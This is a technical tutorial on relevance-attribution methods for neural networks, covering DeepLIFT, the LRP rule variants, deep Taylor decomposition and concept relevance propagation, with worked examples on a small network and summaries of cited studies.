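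The bias share can differ from the score that the network would give to an empty input, although both happen to be −1 in the small network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows the problem with a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 11, the output is 1, and LRP-0 gives 11 to x and −10 to the bias, whereas an input of zero would give an output of 0. At x = 9.9, the output is 0, and x and the bias both receive 0. The relevance of x therefore jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x passes 10, though the output barely changes.

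### Comparing with a baseline input

Shrikumar and colleagues designed their method, DeepLIFT, to avoid this jump. DeepLIFT runs the network on two inputs, the actual one and a baseline, and explains the difference between the two scores. A bias adds the same constant to a unit's sum in both runs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

Δzₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ · Δaⱼ

Here Δ is the value on the actual input minus the value on the baseline. The biases get no relevance, but they still affect the result because they help determine which units are active in each run.

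At a ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the backward signal by Δa / Δz, the average slope of the ReLU between the two runs. When Δz is close to zero, it uses the gradient instead. The signal passes through the weights as in backpropagation, and at the input layer DeepLIFT multiplies it by the difference between the actual input and the baseline. The resulting values add up to the difference in score. For the unit with the bias of −10, a baseline of 0 gives x a relevance of 1 at x = 11, which falls smoothly to 0 as x decreases to 10.

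With a baseline of (0, 0), the small network has h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and a score of −1 for class A. Neither hidden unit's sum is negative at the baseline, so DeepLIFT assigns 6 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, the same values as LRP-0. These add up to 3, the difference between the input's score of 2 and the baseline's score of −1, so DeepLIFT assigns nothing to a bias node.

A baseline of (0, 1) gives a different result. The sum in h₁ is then −1 at the baseline and 3 on the actual input, while its activation goes from 0 to 3:

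- average slope at h₁: 3 / 4
- average slope at h₂: 2 / 2 = 1
- signal at x₁: 2 × (3/4) × 2 + (−1) × 1 × 1 = 2
- relevance of x₁: 2 × 2 = 4
- relevance of x₂: 0, because it equals its baseline

The 4 equals the drop in score from setting x₁ to zero, because x₁ is the only input that differs between the two runs.

DeepLIFT can also find relevance where the gradient is zero. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, so LRP-0 assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias. With a baseline of x = 0, DeepLIFT assigns that 1 to x.

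The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues advise first deciding what to compare the input against. For handwritten digits, they used an image with every pixel set to zero, which is the background value. For DNA sequences, they used the typical frequencies of the four bases, or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

This choice also affects LRP-0 in a ReLU network, because multiplying by the input amounts to measuring each input from zero. An input of zero therefore receives no relevance. Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1 in their larger digit networks, so that blank areas could count as evidence. The maps then showed strong support for "4" in the gap at the top of the digit, which a "9" would close. If white had been coded as 0, those pixels would have had no relevance, however much the network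 relied on them.

In an early test, Shrikumar and colleagues used the 2016 version of DeepLIFT to explain a network trained to detect whether a simulated DNA sequence contains both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT gave high values to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. This illustrates the benefit of a baseline, but one example doesn't show how often a baseline helps.

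The Rescale rule can also mislead. If a network computes the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), inputs of 5 and 3 give an output of 3. With a baseline of zero, the rule assigns all 3 points to x₂ and none to x₁, although the output depends on comparing them. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule for such cases, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Ancona and colleagues found that the Rescale values no longer add up to the difference in score in networks that multiply activations together, as some recurrent networks do.

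### Choosing the starting value

The backward pass can start from any output, and the choice determines what the map explains. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting from the correct class when the network's prediction is wrong, to see what evidence the network found for it. Bach and colleagues tried other classes on a handwritten "2". When they started from the score for "6", the lower part of the digit had positive relevance, because both digits share it. The arc at the top had strongly negative relevance, and the total relevance was negative.

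Bach and colleagues assumed a classifier whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, so zero means maximal uncertainty. A softmax classifier has no such zero point. Adding 10 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the total relevance of each class by 10. An input that raises all scores equally also has no effect on the prediction, yet it gets positive relevance in every class's map.

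Starting from the difference between two scores removes whatever the classes have in common. The maps for the small network are:

| Starting value | x₁ | x₂ | Bias node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score A | 6 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| score B | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| score A − score B | 8 | −5 | −2 | 1 |

The third row is the first row minus the second, so it needs no new rule. Input x₁ gets 8 instead of 6 because it also counts against class B. With two classes, this difference is the log-odds of class A, as in the earlier example of the passenger car and the locomotive.

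For more than two classes, Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) subtract the average over all classes from the last layer's weights. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and gives zero relevance to a unit that contributes equally to every class. In the small network, the subtraction halves the third row to 4, −2.5 and −1.

Probabilities make poor starting values. Replacing the score of 2 with the probability of 0.73 multiplies every value in the map by 0.37 and adds no information about class B. Starting from the probability can also reverse the signs. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, score A is −2, all of it from h₂, and the probability of class A is about 0.02. The rule then gives h₂ a relevance of (−2 / −2) × 0.02 = 0.02, so h₂ appears as evidence for class A even though it lowers the score.

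Treating the softmax or sigmoid as one more layer of the network avoids this error but causes another problem. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it by applying DeepLIFT to a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero. When x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets a relevance of 0.5. When both are 100, each gets only 0.25, because the output can't rise further and the same 0.5 is split between the two inputs. If the backward pass starts from the sum before the sigmoid, x₁ gets 100 in both cases.

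## Choosing propagation rules for each layer

LRP-0 gives noisy maps in deep networks because many units receive positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives 10 and −9.9, so that its activation is 0.1, and suppose its relevance is also 0.1. LRP-0 sends 10 to one lower unit and −9.9 to the other. Both messages vanish as soon as the unit switches off, like the jump in the ReLU(x − 10) example. The other propagation rules shrink these messages in different ways:

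| Rule | Fraction of Rₖ that unit j receives | Messages in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zⱼₖ / zₖ | 10 and −9.9 |
| epsilon (ε = 1) | zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) | 0.91 and −0.90 |
| gamma (γ = 1) | (zⱼₖ + γzⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ(zᵢₖ + γzᵢₖ⁺) | 0.20 and −0.10 |
| z+ | zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢzᵢₖ⁺ | 0.10 and 0 |
| alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | αzⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢzᵢₖ⁺ − βzⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢzᵢₖ⁻ | 0.20 and −0.10 |

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. The sums run over all lower units and the bias node.

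### The epsilon rule

Bach and colleagues added ε to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. A tiny value such as 10⁻⁹ does only that and leaves the map practically the same as with LRP-0. A larger ε also filters relevance, because a unit with a positive sum zₖ passes on only the fraction zₖ / (zₖ + ε) of its relevance and the rest disappears. With ε = 1, a unit whose sum is 100 passes on 99% and a unit whose sum is 0.1 passes on 9%.

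The cost is conservation. For class A in the small network, with ε = 1:

- h₁: (6 / 3) × 2 = 4
- h₂: (−4 / 3) × 2 = −2.67
- from h₁, whose denominator is 3 + 1 = 4: 4 to x₁ and −1 to x₂
- from h₂, whose denominator is 4 + 1 = 5: −1.07 to x₁, −0.53 to x₂ and −0.53 to the bias node
- totals: 2.93 for x₁, −1.53 for x₂ and −0.53 for the bias node

These add up to 0.87, less than half of the score of 2. Computing the bias share as "score minus map" would wrongly count the missing 1.13 as bias relevance. The effect of ε also depends on the size of the activations in a layer, so the same ε can be negligible in one layer and remove most of the relevance in another.

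Some papers print the denominator as zₖ + ε, without the sign. This makes no difference for an active ReLU unit, but a class score can be negative. With a score of −1 and ε = 1, the denominator would be zero.

### The gamma and z+ rules

The gamma rule multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ. With γ = 0, it is the same as LRP-0. As γ grows, it approaches the z+ rule, which drops negative contributions.

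The extra weight limits the size of the messages. In an active ReLU unit, the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, so the positive fractions add up to less than (1 + γ) / γ and the negative ones to less than 1 / γ in size. With γ = 1, the limits are 2 and 1. LRP-0 has no such limits. The gamma rule's limits are not guaranteed for a unit whose sum is negative. For example, contributions of 2 and −4 with γ = 1 give a denominator of zero. This is one reason not to use the gamma rule for the class scores, which can be negative.

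In the small network with γ = 1, the contribution of h₁ to score A counts as 12 instead of 6, while that of h₂ stays at −4. The denominator is 8, so h₁ gets 3 and h₂ gets −1. In the layer below:

- from h₁, with terms 8 and −1: 3.43 to x₁ and −0.43 to x₂
- from h₂, with terms 4, 2 and 2: −0.5 to x₁, −0.25 to x₂ and −0.25 to the bias node
- totals: 2.93 for x₁, −0.68 for x₂ and −0.25 for the bias node

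The total is 2, as it should be. Compared with LRP-0, the evidence against class A has shrunk from −3 to −0.68 for x₂.

The z+ rule gives (2, 0, 0) for x₁, x₂ and the bias node. Only h₁ adds to score A, so it receives all the relevance, which then passes to x₁ because only x₁ adds to h₁. When the score is positive, a z+ map has no negative values, which makes it stable and easy to read. But x₂ gets zero, like an input with no influence, even though setting x₂ to zero would raise the score from 2 to 5. The input may therefore contain evidence against the class even when the map is all red.

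Rule names are not reliable either. *Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bhati, Neha and colleagues, 2024) gives the z+ rule, which has no γ, as its formula for the gamma rule.

### The alpha-beta rule

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Each unit multiplies its relevance by α and divides the result among its positive contributions, then multiplies its relevance by −β and divides that among its negative ones. Since α − β = 1, the two parts add up to the unit's relevance. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. (Some papers write β as a negative number and require α + β = 1, so their "2, −1" is the same rule as α = 2, β = 1.)

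This rule keeps the evidence against the class visible while limiting its size, but it can change the total relevance when a unit has only positive contributions, which isn't obvious from the formula. In the small network with α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ gets 4 and h₂ gets −2. From h₁, x₁ gets 8 and x₂ gets −4. Hidden unit h₂ has contributions of 2, 1 and 1. The rule divides 2 × (−2) = −4 among them, but there are no negative contributions to receive the other +2. The result is 6 for x₁, −5 for x₂ and −1 for the bias node, which adds up to 0 instead of 2.

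Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) point out in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the rule conserves relevance only if every unit has contributions of both signs, a condition the literature leaves implicit. In their example, a score of 6 turns into a total of 18 at the inputs. As a fallback, they have each unit whose contributions all have one sign divide its relevance among them in proportion, with no factor α or β. In the small network, h₂ then sends −1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the map becomes 7, −4.5 and −0.5, which adds up to 2.

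The z+ rule needs the same fallback when a unit has no positive contribution. This can't happen to an active ReLU unit, but it can in networks whose hidden values can be positive or negative. Gibaru and Nyiri tested the z+ rule without the fallback on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image network of this kind, and found that it lost 45% of the class score in the median photograph.

Another side effect is that the total absolute relevance can grow at every layer. With α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with both positive and negative contributions sends out messages whose absolute values add up to three times its relevance. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the absolute values in the map added up to 21 times the class score in the median photograph, even with the fallback.

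### The pixel-bounds rule

The bottom layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixels rather than ReLU activations. Image networks usually receive rescaled pixel values, some of which are negative, and zero may stand for a medium grey. Under LRP-0 and the other rules above, a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance.

The pixel-bounds rule uses the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ that a pixel can take. The fraction of unit k's relevance that pixel i receives is

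(xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − uᵢwᵢₖ⁻) / Σᵢ(xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − uᵢwᵢₖ⁻)

For a positive weight the numerator is (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢₖ, and for a negative weight it is (xᵢ − uᵢ)wᵢₖ. Neither can be negative. Each pixel receives relevance based on its distance from the value that would minimise the unit's activation.

Suppose the inputs of the small network range from 0 to 2, and the z+ rule has assigned a relevance of 2 to h₁ and 0 to h₂. At h₁, the numerator is (2 − 0) × 2 = 4 for x₁ and (1 − 2) × (−1) = 1 for x₂, so x₁ gets 1.6 and x₂ gets 0.4. The value for x₂ is positive because x₂ lowered h₁ by less than it could have, not because it raised the score. With an upper bound of 4, the values would be 1.14 and 0.86, so a wrong bound changes the map with no visible sign of error. Software that rescales the pixels must also rescale the bounds.

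### Different rules at different depths

In practice, researchers rarely use one rule throughout. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview*, discuss how to choose a rule for each layer, and their recommendation for VGG-16 has become a common default. From the output down, it runs:

| Layers | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| top | LRP-0 | a few thousand units serve a thousand classes, so the map should follow the network's function closely |
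| middle | epsilon | it filters out weak and unstable relevance that builds up over many layers |
| lower | gamma | it spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of single pixels |
| input | pixel-bounds | pixels have a fixed range and can be negative |

The order of the rules changes the relevance map. In the small network, using LRP-0 at the top and gamma = 1 below gives 4.86 for x₁, −1.86 for x₂ and −1 for the bias node. LRP-0 passes −4 to h₂, so the first step keeps the evidence against class A. If the z+ rule comes first instead, h₂ gets nothing. No lower rule can recover what the top rule drops, and applying LRP-0 second gives 2.67 for x₁, −0.67 for x₂ and 0 for the bias node.

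The table's reason for the choice of rule in the top layers concerns what the network computes, while the reason for the lower layers is mostly that people find a map easier to understand when it colours a whole ear rather than scattered pixels along its edge. A smoother map is useful, but the smoothness comes from the rule and isn't evidence that the network used the whole ear.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, noted that the practice of using different rules for different layers had developed from visual inspection of relevance maps, and they were the first to measure its effect. They found that combinations of rules put more of the relevance on the object and separated the classes better than a single rule did. This supports mixing rules for image classifiers, but it does not settle which mixture to use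 or where to switch rules in a new architecture.

The following table lists the results for class A in the small network. In the last two rows, the first rule applies to the output layer and the second to the hidden units.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Bias node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| epsilon = 1 | 2.93 | −1.53 | −0.53 | 0.87 |
| gamma = 1 | 2.93 | −0.68 | −0.25 | 2 |
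| z+ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| alpha = 2, beta = 1 | 6 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| the same with fallback | 7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| LRP-0, then gamma = 1 | 4.86 | −1.86 | −1 | 2 |
| z+, then pixel-bounds (0 to 2) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

All the rules agree that x₁ supports class A. On x₂ they range from −5 to 0.4.

### Merging batch normalisation first

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel to keep training stable. Once training is over, it is a fixed linear operation: it subtracts a mean m, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies by a factor g and adds a shift c. A convolution followed by this step computes the same function as a single convolution with the weights and bias

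w′ = w · g / s and b′ = (b − m) · g / s + c

The user should make this replacement before propagating any relevance, because most rules give a different map when one linear operation is split into two. Suppose the sum in h₁ came from a convolution that computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 5 = 8, followed by a normalisation that subtracts 5, so the result is still 3. Under the z+ rule, h₁ has a relevance of 2, and the normalisation passes all of it to the convolution. The positive contributions to the convolution are 4 from x₁ and 5 from the bias, so x₁ gets 0.89 and the bias node gets 1.11. After merging, x₁ gets the full 2. LRP-0 gives the same map either way, because the two constants cancel.

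A normalisation that follows a ReLU can't merge with the layer before it. It has to go into the weights of the next layer.

The example shows a general weakness of these rules. A method has "implementation invariance" if it gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, lists this property for LRP only under conditions that include the absence of biases. Merging removes one common source of arbitrary differences between maps, but others remain.

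### Deep Taylor decomposition

So far the argument for these rules has been that they give cleaner maps. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave a theoretical argument in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017). They treat a unit's relevance as a function of the activations below it and look for a root point, a set of lower activations at which that relevance would be zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root then gives each lower unit a message equal to the slope times the difference between the unit's actual activation and its value at the root.

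Hidden unit h₁ computes 2x₁ − x₂ and has an activation of 3. If its relevance is proportional to its activation, a root is any point where 2x₁ = x₂. The path from the actual input (2, 1) to the root decides the rule:

- Lower both inputs towards zero in proportion. The root is (0, 0), and the terms are 2 × 2 = 4 and −1 × 1 = −1. This is LRP-0.
- Lower only x₁. The root is (0.5, 1), and the terms are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 0. This is the z+ rule.
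- Lower x₁ towards 0 and raise x₂ towards 2. The root is (0.8, 1.6), and the terms are 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 and −1 × (−0.6) = 0.6. This is the pixel-bounds rule.

The terms add up to 3 in every case. The gamma rule comes from lowering x₁ faster than x₂. A root plays the same role as the baseline in DeepLIFT, except that each unit has its own root, and a hidden layer's root activations may not be ones that any real image would produce.

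Some units have no usable root. The sum in h₂ is x₁ + x₂ + 1, so if the inputs can't be negative, the positive bias always keeps it above zero.

In *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022), Sixt and Landgraf found that the decomposition is equivalent to gradient times input if the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, so it can't justify any rule that departs from LRP-0. If the roots may move with the input, a suitable choice of roots can justify any map. They also found that the roots used in practice lay outside the input's linear region, the region in which the same units are active. A first-order expansion is exact only within such a region.

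This is a strong objection to using the theory as evidence that a map is right. The rules can still be used as procedures, and the root points still help to show what each rule compares the input with. But saying that a map "follows from deep Taylor decomposition" adds little information beyond the name of the rule.

### One entropy problem for all the rules

Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules in another way, as solutions of one optimisation problem. The unknowns are the amounts of relevance that flow along the connections of the network. The flow has to meet these conditions:

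- At every hidden unit, as much relevance leaves as arrives.
- The flow at the chosen class adds up to its score.
- The flow at every other class adds up to zero.

Many flows meet these conditions. To pick one, they use the forward pass to compute a reference number ρⱼₖ for each connection, then choose the flow whose proportions at each unit are closest to the reference proportions, as measured by relative entropy. For two lists of shares q and p that each add up to 1, relative entropy is Σ q log(q / p), which is zero only if the lists are identical. The chosen flow sends the fraction ρⱼₖ / Σᵢρᵢₖ of unit k's relevance to unit j.

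Using the contributions zⱼₖ as the reference gives LRP-0. Using only the positive contributions gives the z+ rule, and weighting positive and negative contributions separately gives the alpha-beta rule. Relative entropy requires non-negative shares, so Gibaru and Nyiri extend the method for LRP-0 by comparing absolute values and adding a separate condition on the signs.

The derivation proves less than the word "optimal" suggests. The smallest possible difference is always zero, because a flow that copies the reference's proportions always exists. Any conserving rule with proportions computed from the forward pass is therefore optimal for a reference made of those proportions. This includes the deliberately bad rule from Bach and colleagues that divides relevance according to the absolute size of the contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which reference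 to use or guarantee faithfulness.

The framework is still useful for checking rules, since treating conservation as a constraint exposed the flaw in alpha-beta. It also led to a proof that LRP-0 maps can jump where a ReLU switches on, while z+ maps stay continuous there. Maps from all the rules can jump where max-pooling selects a different position. A test on VGG-16 added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to 40 photographs. In a typical photograph, this switched 176 of 13.6 million ReLUs and changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for z+ and 0.07% for alpha-beta with the fallback.

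They also propose new rules, one of which lets α vary from unit to unit. A unit's α is its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and the remaining share, 1 − α, goes to the negative contributions with a positive sign. In the small network, h₁ has an α of 3/4 and a relevance of 2, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. Input x₂ thus appears as evidence for class A because it lowered h₁'s activation, which conflicts with the meaning Bach and colleagues intended for positive relevance.

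Another rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, compares the flow with the reference on every connection at once instead of unit by unit. It takes many passes through the network, and its result depends on the scale of the hidden units. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden units contribute 4 and 1 to a score of 5. The z+ rule sends 4 through the first unit, and the Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the Sinkhorn rule's figure from 3.33 to 4.29.

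### How the rules differ on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri applied the rules to VGG-16 on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They gave every bias its own node, started from the score of the predicted class, and used a single rule for the whole network except for max-pooling.

| Rule | Largest conservation error | Share of score left to biases | Share of negative relevance | Seconds per image |
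|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 92% | 50% | 0.11 |
| z+ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16% | 0% | 0.16 |
| alpha = 2, beta = 1 with fallback | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 32% | 20% | 0.26 |
| activity-weighted alpha | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9% | 0% | 22 |

The conservation errors, measured relative to the score, are no larger than rounding would produce. This confirms that the software works, but it doesn't help in choosing between the rules, because all of them pass this check.

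The rules differ much more in the bias column. Under LRP-0, positive and negative pixels alternate and nearly cancel, so together the pixels account for only 8% of the score. An LRP-0 map of VGG-16 that omits the bias share therefore leaves out most of the score it is supposed to distribute. With the same network and photographs, the z+ rule assigns 16% of the score to the biases. So the bias share depends on the rule as much as on the network, and a low share does not show that the biases mattered little.

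The signs of the relevance values need the same caution. Half of the relevance in the LRP-0 maps is negative, while the z+ maps have no negative relevance by construction. Neither figure measures how much evidence against the class the network found.

The figures show why few people use LRP-0 alone on a deep network, and its maps also did barely better than random ones in a removal test. The smoother rules have a drawback too, as their maps hardly changed when Gibaru and Nyiri explained the second-ranked class instead. These experiments did not include the epsilon, gamma or pixel-bounds rules, or the usual combination of rules by depth, so they don't show how that combination compares with the others.

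### What to report with a map

Because the propagation rule changes the map so much, a study that says only that it used LRP doesn't give readers enough to reproduce or judge its result. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use such maps, though they note that it is not an agreed standard. It covers the model and output, the features and their display, the baseline, the meaning of "absent", the sampling or path, the mathematical properties, the approximation error, a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses. The propagation rule is not one of the ten items, but they list it among the main things to specify for backpropagation methods.

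Applied to LRP, the checklist comes to the following:

- Model and output: the network, the input, and whether the backward pass started from a class score, a difference of scores or a probability.
- Features and display: whether the map shows single pixels, sums over the three colours or larger patches, and whether the picture shows signed or absolute values. Any clipping or smoothing belongs here too. Gibaru and Nyiri, for example, scale each picture to the 99.5th percentile of its absolute values.
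- Rule: the formula for each layer and not just its name, with the values of ε, γ, α and β. This includes the treatment of biases and max-pooling, the fallback for units whose contributions all have one sign, and whether batch normalisation was merged first.
- Reference values: the pixel bounds, and what a pixel value of zero stands for after rescaling.
- Conservation: the class score, the sum of the map, the bias share and any relevance that the rule lost. Sarpong and Commey credit LRP in general with adding up to the score, but the epsilon rule does not, and neither does alpha-beta without the fallback.
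- Evidence: a check that the map depends on the trained weights, at least one measurement of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses of the chosen rules.

For the small network, this statement would be enough: "score of class A, 2; LRP-0 at the output and gamma = 1 below; biases included in the denominators; map (4.86, −1.86); bias share −1; no relevance lost." For a deep network, the statement needs a line for each group of layers, and most of it can be copied from the software's settings file.

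## Reading the flow through hidden channels

A relevance map over the pixels shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not which features the network detected there. If the map highlights a dog's head, the network may have responded to the ears, the fur or the collar. LRP computes a relevance for every hidden unit as it works back to the pixels, and these intermediate values can narrow down which features mattered.

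### Relevance by layer and by channel

In a convolutional layer, each channel has one unit per position, so the channel's relevances form a small grid. Adding the grids of all channels together gives a coarse relevance map of the image for that layer. Adding up the relevances within one channel gives the channel's relevance, the part of the class score that passes through it.

*A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2021) presents a program with several displays of this kind. The program draws a relevance map after each group of layers and shows each channel's relevance map next to its activation map. It also plots each channel's positive and negative relevance separately, because two large values of opposite sign can add up to almost zero.

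The user can then switch off some channels and run the network again. In one example, VGG-16 ranked "street sign" first for a street scene and "parking meter" second. Switching off a group of high-relevance channels in an early layer moved "parking meter" to first place, while switching off low-relevance channels had little effect. But the high-relevance channels also had large activations, so the example doesn't show that relevance is a better guide than activation.

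People who tried the program suggested drawing lines between the maps of adjacent groups of layers to show how relevance spreads. LRP provides the values for these lines, because each message from a unit to a lower unit is the flow along one connection. If line width shows the size of a flow, colour has to show its sign. For class A in the small network, LRP-0 sends 6 to h₁ and −4 to h₂. The widths add up to 10 although the score is 2, so a thick line may carry relevance that another line cancels.

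### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, extended LRP to show where in the image a single channel finds its evidence. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) has three steps:

1. Run LRP from the class score down to the chosen layer.
2. Keep the relevance of one channel, at all its positions, and set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
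3. Continue down to the input with the usual propagation rules.

The message from unit k to unit j becomes (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · δₖ · Rₖ, where δₖ is 1 if k belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The user can also keep several channels or set conditions in several layers at once, and each map takes one backward pass.

If the rule conserves relevance, the map for one channel adds up to that channel's relevance, and the maps for all channels of a layer add up to the ordinary map. In the small network, with h₁ and h₂ as two channels, LRP-0 gives:

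| | x₁ | x₂ | Bias node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through h₁ | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| through h₂ | −2 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| ordinary map | 6 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The ordinary map hides the fact that x₁ works in both directions: it supports class A through h₁ and counts against it through h₂.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) extends this accounting to any set of hidden units. It assigns a relevance to every walk (a route through the network with one unit per layer) and adds up the relevances of those that pass through the chosen units. The sums obey the laws of probability, except that they can be negative. The relevance of x₁ given h₁, defined by analogy with conditional probability, is 8/6, or 133%, and that of x₂ is −33%, so neither is a share in the ordinary sense.

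*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP beyond images, to a convolutional network that reads windows of DNA and has one output per cell type. The resulting maps show which bases affect a cell type's output through a given channel. The first layer uses the flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of how much each contributed. Neighbouring bases therefore differ in these maps only because different first-layer units cover them.

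### Example images for a channel

A conditional map doesn't show what a channel responds to. To find out, researchers usually collect the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a channel can be very active without affecting the output, so they collect the images in which it has the most relevance for a class, a method they call relevance maximisation. They then use the channel's conditional map to hide the parts of each image that the channel did not use. Since relevance depends on the class, one channel can have a different set of examples for each class.

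A person then has to name what the examples have in common. Labels such as "fur" or "black eyes" are therefore interpretations, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. The method also treats each channel as one concept, although a network may spread a concept over several channels or use one channel for several concepts.

Achtibat and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary map highlighted the bird's head, as it did for nearly every bird. The channel maps and examples suggested that the network had also used the dotted plumage on the body, and summing the conditional maps showed that the dots were the most relevant feature. They also divided the photograph into small regions and labelled each with its most relevant channels. This "concept atlas" showed that the "red spot" channel, which responded mainly to the head,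 also responded to a red stripe in the tail.

A graph shows how a channel builds on lower ones. The width of the line between two channels is the sum of all messages between them, over all positions. In the graph for a photograph of a bee-eater, which starts from a channel labelled "animal on branch", the strongest flows lead to lower channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and colourful feathers or threads. The graph shows only the two strongest flows from each channel, so it leaves out some of the relevance.

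### Relevant channels that the network can do without

One demonstration uses an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark. The ordinary map highlighted the band containing the watermark, and Achtibat and colleagues looked up the channels with the most relevance there. The images that activated these channels most strongly suggested that they detect white strokes. The images for which the channels were most relevant narrowed this to white strokes in written characters.

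They then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark channels helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. A channel's high relevance therefore doesn't mean that the network needs it.

They also searched in the other direction, for the classes in which channel 361, one of these channels, had the most relevance. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers carried similar watermarks. But the network also used the channel to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it to remove the shortcut could make the network worse at recognising classes with these features, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the network class by class.

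Another example shows why activations alone can mislead. Four channels of a VGG-16 network responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps looked partly alike. For a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little or no relevance for either class, but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels because their activations were similar would have removed a distinction that the network used.

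### Do channel maps help people?

Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 25 participants for each explanation method. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw an explanation and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border had an effect | Correct when it had none |
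|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over steps from a baseline to the input. Participants who saw maps from integrated gradients scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the maps barely helped with this task, yet these participants were the most confident in their answers. CRP had the lowest score for clarity, perhaps because it gave people more to take in.

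CRP's advantage is large, but participants already knew which artefact to look for, and finding an unknown shortcut is harder. The CRP group also saw example images while the others saw a single map, so the study can't separate the effect of the conditional maps from that of the examples. Even with CRP, participants wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

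### From an image region to its channels

CRP starts from a channel and finds its evidence in the image. The opposite question is which channels carry the evidence from a given region, such as a dog's head. One can answer it by running CRP for every channel and summing each map over the region, as in the concept atlas. This takes one backward pass per channel, and a layer of VGG-16 can have 512 channels.

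Gibaru and Nyiri found a shortcut that gives the same numbers with one forward pass per region:

1. Run LRP once to get the relevance of every hidden unit.
2. Give each input in the region the value 1, and every other input and bias node the value 0.
3. Pass these values up through the network. Each unit's value, which they call a potential, is the sum of the values below it, each multiplied by the fraction of relevance that the propagation rule would send there.
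4. Multiply each unit's relevance by its potential.

The potential is the share of a unit's relevance that ends up in the region. It can be interpreted this way only under a rule without negative messages, such as the z+ rule, which follows only positive contributions. With LRP-0 the sums still hold, but a potential can exceed 1 or be negative. In the small network, the potential of h₁ for x₁ is 4/3, the same ratio as before.

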